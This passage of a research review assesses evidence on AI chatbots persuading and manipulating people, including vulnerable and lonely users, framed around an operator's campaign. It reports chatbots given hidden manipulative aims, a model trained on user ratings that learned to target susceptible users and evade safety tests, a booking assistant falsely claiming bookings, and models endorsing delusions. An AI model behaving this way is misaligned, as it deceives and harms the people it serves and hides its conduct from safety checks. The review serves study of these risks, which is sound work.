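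So on average the method works in both directions, but it produced fewer large shifts towards a conspiracy theory than away from one. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. That 7 per cent is probably the nearest thing in this research to an estimate of *b* for a false belief. But it applies to people who started out undecided, and many of the strangers an operator contacted would already have a view.

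Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but barely affected its ability to debunk one. Sometimes the model argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead by selecting true statements, much as a recruiter can with genuine reports of a massacre.

Newer models varied greatly in how they changed belief in the theories. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, but this protects people only from operators who can't switch to another model.

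The induced beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the experiment without safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief by 19 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. But the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it straight away, whereas an isolated person who regularly confides only in the chatbot may never hear a correction.

Costello and colleagues also asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory. Arguments against the theory greatly reduced people's willingness to post in its favour, while arguments for it increased that willingness only slightly, if at all. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Such caution should slow the spread of a theory, but could also make it harder for friends and family to notice that somebody has come to believe it.

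### From answers to actions

Most of these experiments measure what people say in a survey, which is easier than acting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

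The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Relying on facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although all eight worked. Chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who did not yet support a cause and the behaviour of people who already did. Of the four stages of a campaign, *a* therefore does not simply follow from *b*. An operator might find it easier to get a sympathiser to act than to convert a non-supporter, at least when the action takes as little effort as signing.

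Giving money is a slightly bigger step. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Both amounts are far smaller than the sums fraudsters ask for.

Most of the effects that researchers have followed up faded.

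| Study | Outcome | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on UK policies | Not comparable | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
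| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charitable donation | 21 pence of £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

These effects remained after brief contact, but an operator could keep talking to the same person. It is uncertain whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or weaken it. Claude's success declined over ten quiz questions, which suggests the effect would weaken, but a quiz is a poor model of a friendship. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found only a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, but its chatbot worked covertly and seldom had a chance to raise the subject, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

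All these studies used adults who had agreed to take part, usually for a fee, so they provide little evidence about *r*, the share of strangers who would reply and keep talking. Even people who already use chatbots seldom discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently from the participants in their contest with human experts.

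In most of the experiments, participants had no time to build up trust in the persuader, although Velez and colleagues let people get used to their chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue. Few of the topics concerned the participants' own lives. Somebody who is lonely or grieving might be much easier to persuade than the average volunteer, or might care too little about policy to listen. No survey experiment could ethically try to talk people into violence, and Costello and colleagues would not even let participants publish the conspiracy posts they had written.

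## Experiments with covertly manipulative chatbots

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues openly. An operator targeting vulnerable people could seldom do this, because few people would keep talking to a stranger who admitted wanting their savings. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers give the chatbot a goal hidden from participants and measure how far they move towards it.

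### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments, with nine studies and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on investments and one on health supplements. Participants rated their opinion, then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over a set of cards with short written arguments. They then rated their opinion again and could act on it.

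The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into a risky fund. They also told one version to use specific manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone or invent information. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, but not how far people would have moved without either.

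The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome after a chatbot conversation with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The first figure in each cell is for the chatbot told to manipulate, and the second is for the chatbot given only the hidden goal. A dagger marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
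|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Belief switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Committed money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The ratios make the differences look larger than the percentages do. Among people who had preferred the other fund, 65 per cent switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot, 62 per cent after talking to the one given only a goal, and 35 per cent after reading the cards.

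The finance results also look dramatic partly because the finance cards were weak. They greatly strengthened the beliefs of only 17 per cent of people who already leaned the right way or were neutral, compared with 58 per cent for the health cards. The researchers suggest that discussing the funds helped people engage with technical details that they had skimmed on the cards.

In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards, strengthening the beliefs of 50 per cent of people. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. The researchers think the model's safety training on medical topics may have made it stick rigidly to the information it had been given. An operator might avoid this problem by using a model without such training, although the health cards, which were presented as reviews by other users, would still have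 been hard to beat.

Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief. About 40 per cent of people signed a petition after talking to either policy chatbot, compared with 34 per cent after reading the cards. In finance, 62 per cent staked a bonus of about a dollar on their investment plan after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. Investing the bonus was not obviously a bad decision. These outcomes are proxies for harm, since causing real harm would have been unethical.

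### Whether manipulative techniques add anything

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the chatbot's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal.

The chatbot told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other, but its results were little different. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, it did reliably better in only three of twelve comparisons, none of them in public policy and none involving an action. Most of the effect seems to have come from the chatbots having a goal and a conversation in which to pursue it.

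Some cues may even have been counterproductive. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it blamed or disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. This is worrying because extremist propaganda relies heavily on the last two techniques. But these are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

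The cue counts are rough, because people do not agree closely on which sentences are manipulative. The model's labels matched those of experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched those of ordinary people on only 57 per cent of a set containing many borderline cases. In a small sample of those difficult cases, experts agreed only weakly with the model's labels, and no better than chance with those of ordinary people. The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is still probably too large to be an artefact.

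Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to take the suggested actions on health and policy, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read the cards, so they don't establish that Indians are more susceptible to chatbots. The differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country are to sign petitions or spend a bonus. Still, they suggest that an operator or safety tester could be badly wrong to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

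Many participants did not notice that the chatbot was working towards a goal of its own. People in the finance studies gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was the same whether or not the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them.

### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that compared manipulative chatbots with a neutral one. The 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations, either choosing a product or dealing with an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, which included a product that didn't exist and, for emotional problems, self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking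 to a chatbot.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful product | Moved to the best product | Moved to a harmful way of coping | Moved to the best way of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden harmful aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim plus psychological strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The trial's abstract gives slightly different figures for choices of harmful products, 35.8 per cent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent with the one that had only a hidden aim. By those figures, the hidden aim increased harmful choices by about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still a large effect. Some of the damage came from the loss of good advice, because people chose the best product in nearly a third of financial decisions with the neutral chatbot and in hardly any with the manipulative ones.

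Adding psychological strategies again did not increase harmful choices, and it may also have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to detect. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 per cent of people who used the chatbot with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the chatbot given only an aim. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent noticed any such signs with either chatbot. Most people in every group still described their chatbot as helpful.

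With six combinations of subject and chatbot, each group had only about 39 people. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to spend money or live with the consequences. The researchers rightly excluded people whose physical or mental health might put them at risk of distress, but this left out some of the people an operator might find easiest to manipulate.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations closer to everyday chatbot use. They asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to choose a realistic question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging emotional dependence, selling something or extracting personal details. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit users, such as encouraging them to rest or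 seek support from other people. A control group talked to a model with no hidden aim.

Beliefs moved an average of 5.83 points out of 100 toward the hidden aim, compared with 1.44 points in the control group. The researchers call this a small effect, but it combines two very different results. Harmful aims moved people by about 10 points, while beneficial aims moved them by roughly nothing or slightly in the opposite direction. If the groups were about equal in size, their averages would imply an overall shift nearer 4 points than 5.83, so the comparison between harmful and beneficial aims is more informative than the overall figure.

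Shen and colleagues point out that many participants probably already agreed that rest is good and that friends matter, which left a beneficial chatbot little room to persuade them. The result therefore does not mean that people are naturally easier to persuade of harmful things. Giving the model a profile of the participant's background, values and personality made no clear difference, which matches most research on open persuasion.

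In both of these experiments, people had come for advice on the subject that the chatbot was meant to influence. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot lacked this advantage because it had to wait for politics to come up. A fraudster posing as a financial adviser would have it, but a recruiter posing as a friend might have to wait a long time for an opening, or create one and risk arousing suspicion.

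### Drawing out secrets

Sometimes an operator wants to get information from a target more than to change their beliefs. A password or an embarrassing confession can be valuable in itself, and details about the target's life can help later in the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested how well AI systems can extract such information.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Anna Gausen described experiments in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players hide information and try to work out what others are hiding. Participants had an incentive not to share information if they were talking to an AI, but Gausen said the AI systems were still "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

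The talk gave no figures for how often the systems succeeded or how far they outperformed people, so "superhuman" could mean slightly better or far better. Revealing a secret in a game also does little harm, so people might guard a bank password much more carefully. They might be less careful with an ordinary detail about their family, because outside a game nobody has told them that it is worth hiding.

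The incentive not to confide in an AI protects people only if they can recognise one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. A month of conversation would give a chatbot many more opportunities to make mistakes than five minutes of small talk. But few targets try to work out whether the other party is human, as these participants did.

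### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Participants in the experiments above had agreed to take part in research, even if they didn't know its full purpose. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasive AI on people who had not agreed to take part in any study. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

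The accounts invented personal experience to support their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

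The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. For the third kind, the team trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. Personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and the third kind 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for replies by human users. The draft ranks the personalised replies above 98 per cent of the forum's expert debaters, and reports that no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

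The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. It had broken their rules against AI-generated comments, but they objected mainly that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared lasting damage to the forum because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

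Swissinfo reports that a researcher presented the project to the university's ethics committee in April 2024, before the experiment began. It was one of four studies presented, and the only one to use AI bots. The committee advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the experiment quickly went beyond these.

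The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk. Reddit then banned the accounts and said it would make "formal legal demands". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the university was investigating. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data. So they withdrew the work because of how they had treated people, rather than because anyone had shown the results to be wrong.

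Even so, the success rates may be too high. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted, and users who had changed their minds may have been less likely to delete theirs. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent, although that count may include follow-up replies in the same discussion.

The comparison with people also favours the AI. Each AI reply was selected as the best of 16 drafts, whereas the 3 per cent covers direct replies from everybody on the forum, including people who gave the matter little thought. The ranking against experts is a better test. But people can award a delta out of courtesy as well as to report a changed mind, and nobody checked whether those who awarded one still held the new opinion a week later.

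The experiment also cannot show whether the lies helped. The researchers did not assign the false identities at random, so nobody can compare replies that used them with otherwise similar replies that didn't. But the almost identical results for personalised and generic replies fit the other evidence that personal details add little.

The 18 per cent figure is a very poor estimate of *b*, the share of targets whose beliefs would change enough to be useful to an operator, because everybody in the experiment had written down an opinion and asked strangers to argue with it. Most people an operator contacts have not done this. The Zurich experiment is better evidence about concealment, because a small team ran AI accounts with invented lives on a busy, closely moderated forum for four months and the forum's members apparently did not notice.

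### Why simulated targets are a poor substitute

Experiments with people are slow and expensive and can't go as far as causing real harm, so many researchers use a second language model to play the target. The results can differ greatly from those from experiments with people.

Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both real and simulated participants. The simulated participants were models told to be more or less knowledgeable and more or less resistant. When the chatbot was told to manipulate, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of its responses to simulated participants, compared with 30.3 per cent of its responses to real ones. When it had only a hidden goal, the rates were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent.

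The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation. Some of it may also come from the chatbot's instructions, which they could make more aggressive in the simulation because there was nobody to harm. In both settings, the instruction to manipulate increased the cues roughly threefold, and fear, guilt and disparaging other groups were the most common cues. But the simulation alone would have made the model seem more than twice as manipulative as it was with people.

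Those figures concern only what the chatbot wrote, not how people reacted to it. Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict how far each participant's beliefs had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match, but they consistently underestimated the size of the changes. Since simulations can exaggerate the manipulation and models can underestimate its effect, no simple correction would turn simulated results into human ones.

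*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulated both sides of the conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The model played 3,309 targets, based on the characteristics of real respondents to an American social survey, and an influencer that tried to make each target's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how much money and time it would give to the belief, how it felt about opponents, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war.

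The targets became more extreme on every measure than people in a control group that discussed the same belief neutrally. The effect was stronger when the influencer built on a belief the target already considered important than when it promoted one the target considered unimportant. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that chatbots mainly changed the behaviour of people who already supported a cause.

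Even so, the simulated targets did not respond much like people. The unimportant beliefs came from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches" and a claim that rainy days are more productive than sunny ones. Pushing these beliefs was enough to increase the model's stated willingness to go to war. A person who said the same would almost certainly be joking, but a model playing a role may just be continuing an increasingly heated conversation.

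Seckin and colleagues recognised that the model might be drifting or going along with the influencer, so they tested for this by asking about related beliefs. Those became more extreme too, while unrelated ones stayed fairly stable. But the related beliefs were often close in meaning to the originals. In one pair, the first statement linked time outdoors to well-being and the second linked fresh air to clarity of mind. A model could rate both similarly because they resemble each other, without having anything like a person's network of convictions.

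The study was mainly about AI agents. An operator might find it easier to manipulate someone's AI assistant than to manipulate that person directly, particularly if the assistant can make payments or has access to private information. The simulated targets' growing willingness to commit money is more relevant to such attacks than to human radicalisation.

A simulated target also replies every time, so *r*, the share of people who reply and keep talking, is 100 per cent by design. A real person might stop replying because of work or because a relative saw the messages. Because a simulated target faces no consequences for saying it would commit violence, its answers can't be used to estimate *a*, the share of persuaded people who would act. Gausen argues that automated tests are useful for finding out how a model behaves, but that only trials with people can measure its influence, which depends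 on who the person is, how long the contact lasts and the setting.

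## Who is more easily influenced, and how attachment forms

A simulated target follows its instructions, but real people differ, and someone who is easy to influence at one stage of a campaign may be hard to influence at another. A lonely widower might answer every stranger but refuse to send any of them money, so an operator would lose him at the last stage. An operator would lose a student who ignores strangers at the first stage, even if she might believe almost anything a close friend tells her.

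The stages need separating because young people may be more likely to turn to AI for companionship or support, while older people may be more likely to become attached once they do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before running the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The odds that someone had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half a 20-year-old's. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), older participants tended to end up more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the participants' average age was 40, so the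 trial provides little evidence about people in their eighties.

Lonely people may be easier for an operator to reach. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Loneliness was more common among those who often talked online to strangers or to friends they knew only online, and people who already talk to strangers are presumably easier to contact. The survey can't show whether those conversations make people lonely or whether lonely people look for strangers to talk to.

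The evidence is thinnest for some of the people most readily thought of as vulnerable, such as those with dementia, a psychotic illness or a recent bereavement. The chatbot trials were not designed to compare these groups with everyone else, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people at risk of distress. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and note that reports of mental health crises among chatbot users suggest a more direct route to harm for some people. Dementia might make it harder to check a claim or remember a warning, but it could also make it harder to carry out a complicated request. Grief usually eases, so a survey would catch only the people who were grieving at the time.

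### Who turns to chatbots for company

In the Gallup survey, 33 per cent of young people said they had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Kirk and colleagues also found that 33 per cent of UK adults had used AI for companionship or support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), from Elon University, found significant emotional or social involvement with AI among 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet. These surveys asked different questions, and the headline figures can include people who used AI in these ways only once or twice.

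Most of these users are not isolated. About 93 per cent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7 per cent used AI as a companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would still have such a friendship. People can also use a companion without being devoted to it. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12 per cent of Polish users did.

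The best figures on delusional use come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, the model endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or a user's belief that they had a grand spiritual identity. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

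Those figures count conversations, so they do not give the share of users affected, and one troubled person may account for many of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a single transcript what someone went on to believe or do. They did find that some users had adopted conspiracy theories endorsed by the model and then acted on them.

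Signs of vulnerability generally coincided with a higher potential for harm and more evidence of actual harm. This is some of the most direct evidence that vulnerable people fare worse in ordinary chatbot use. But the vulnerability and harm ratings came from the same transcripts, and a person describing a persecution delusion might score highly on both whatever the chatbot replied.

### How attachment grows

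*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) identifies four parts of relationships with AI companions: what users think the chatbot is, the one-sided bond they form with it, the gradual exchange of more personal information, and the effect on their wellbeing. Users can overestimate what a chatbot is. Since the 1960s, people have credited even very simple chatbots with empathy and intentions, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after an early MIT program.

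Attachment theory offers one reason why some people might bond with a chatbot more readily than others. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people are more likely to become attached to celebrities or objects when those close to them do not reliably make them feel secure. The paper argues that companion chatbots, unlike most other substitutes for human company, also make people want to look after them. The argument is theoretical, and researchers have not yet applied attachment theory to chatbots systematically.

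Kirk and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, tested how a chatbot's manner affects attachment. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, to raise or lower its warmth in measured steps. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. For four weeks, 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

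| Outcome over the month | Warm versions compared with cold ones, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People's attachment grew even as their enjoyment faded. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

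Over the month, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. This does not mean that all of them became dependent, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if both ratings had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The comparison between versions is better evidence. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Warmth and personal conversation together produced one additional case for every 11 people.

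Personal conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, and warm versions with no memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones. *Tailored to you* similarly found that, over five days of relationship advice, closeness depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. In a pilot for that study, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers had to change its instructions.

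Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. But all their participants knew they were talking to a machine, and people might respond differently to the same warmth from a chatbot posing as a person.

None of these trials tried to exploit attachment, so they are much stronger evidence for a higher *r*, the share of people who keep talking, than for a higher *b*, the share whose beliefs change. Greater reliance suggests that attached users might follow a chatbot's advice more readily. But in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, four weeks of familiarity did not make covert political persuasion very effective.

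### Loneliness as cause and effect

Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers warned that the survey could not show why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their levels at the start. Because participants chose how long to use it beyond the five-minute minimum, the trial can't establish that longer use caused these differences.

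But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also spent more time with ChatGPT, without either causing the other. People who tended to avoid their emotions also became lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. These two findings are also correlations, and they come from an exploratory analysis.

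Average loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the time of year as causes of either change.

The trials also found different effects from personal conversations. In Fang's trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything. In Kirk's, people assigned personal topics became more attached than those who discussed politics. Both results may be right because the comparison groups differed, but they make it hard to say that one kind of conversation creates dependence.

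Agreeable chatbots might weaken other relationships by making them seem like hard work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot. This group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who used a neutral chatbot. They also felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, although it remembered nothing between conversations.

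In a separate study by the same team, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. This could help an operator, because a friend who heard about the problem might spot the manipulation. But the effects were small, and in the three-week trial the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others or make them less humble.

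Some lonely users probably benefit. Kirk and Fang both cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness and helped to prevent suicide. In Kirk's trial, warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, although this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, people's emotional and social health was no better or worse with a warm version than with a cold one. People who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The average effect is therefore close to zero, which is reassuring about most users but could hide a few who are badly harmed and others who are greatly helped.

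### How training on approval can single people out

A chatbot can come to treat susceptible people differently without anybody intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Developers can train a model on ratings from its users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which cost nothing to collect. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. One set of conversations resembled therapy, with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The process worked like this:

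1. The model answers many users. Its wording varies at random, so some answers are slightly more encouraging than others.
2. The users rate the answers. Most approve of sound advice, but a few approve of whatever supports the thing they already want to do.
3. Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely.
4. The altered model answers more users, and the cycle repeats until small changes have added up to large ones.

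Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 reward encouragement and the other 980 reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 980 people. A model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000, so training on ratings favours the second model, even though nobody has told it to look for gullible people.

When only 2 per cent of simulated users were open to its influence, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with nearly everybody else. It identified them from clues in the user descriptions. Some descriptions implied that a user was gullible or overdependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

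Ordinary safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem when 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests did not contain the clues that set off the harmful answers. Adding safety examples to the training did not help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate task, a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming to have made a booking and began to talk users out of wanting one.

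The experiment showed what training on ratings could do, but it did not show that any commercial chatbot had learned to behave this way. The users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The models were also small, even by the standards of 2024.

Later studies with real people support some of the assumptions behind the experiment. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A model Anthropic trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes preferred the riskier answer. These risky conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why, and the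 people giving feedback may have changed.

Kirk's results also show that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them. The rest preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, so training on approval would not always push a model towards flattery.

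An operator who trained a model on payments instead of ratings would create a similar incentive, but with far less data. Williams and colleagues had 76,800 starting points for the therapy conversations alone, along with ratings of the model's answers. The operator in the earlier example would have only about fifty payments. They would get far more replies than payments, but a model trained to get replies might become good at prolonging conversations with people who never pay.

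### How little the label predicts

So many people count as vulnerable that the label is little help in predicting what any one of them will do. Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries found that about almost a quarter* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of people surveyed felt very or fairly lonely, with the highest rate among those aged 19 to 29. ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* warns that companion chatbots could speed up the radicalisation of "disgruntled, lonely, and disenfranchised youth anywhere". That might be true of a few of them, but the article gives no data on how many, and the description fits many millions of people who will never harm anyone.

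The difficulty comes from the base rate, meaning how common something is in a population before anything is known about an individual. Suppose an operator could get one person in 10,000 to do what it wanted, and that lonely people were three times as likely as others to do it. If 24 per cent of people were lonely, about two in every 10,000 lonely people would do it. About half of all the people who did it would not be lonely, so a programme that protected only lonely people would miss them.

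More specific circumstances may be more informative. In the Gallup survey, young people without close friendships of any kind stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. Freeland Fisher draws on a 2026 study by the Rithm Project in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* to argue that people's social circumstances may affect their relationships as much as their use of AI does. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, also examines why the same technology leads to such different outcomes. The interviews can suggest explanations, but everyone in the study was already in such a relationship, so it can't show who would have entered one or walked away.

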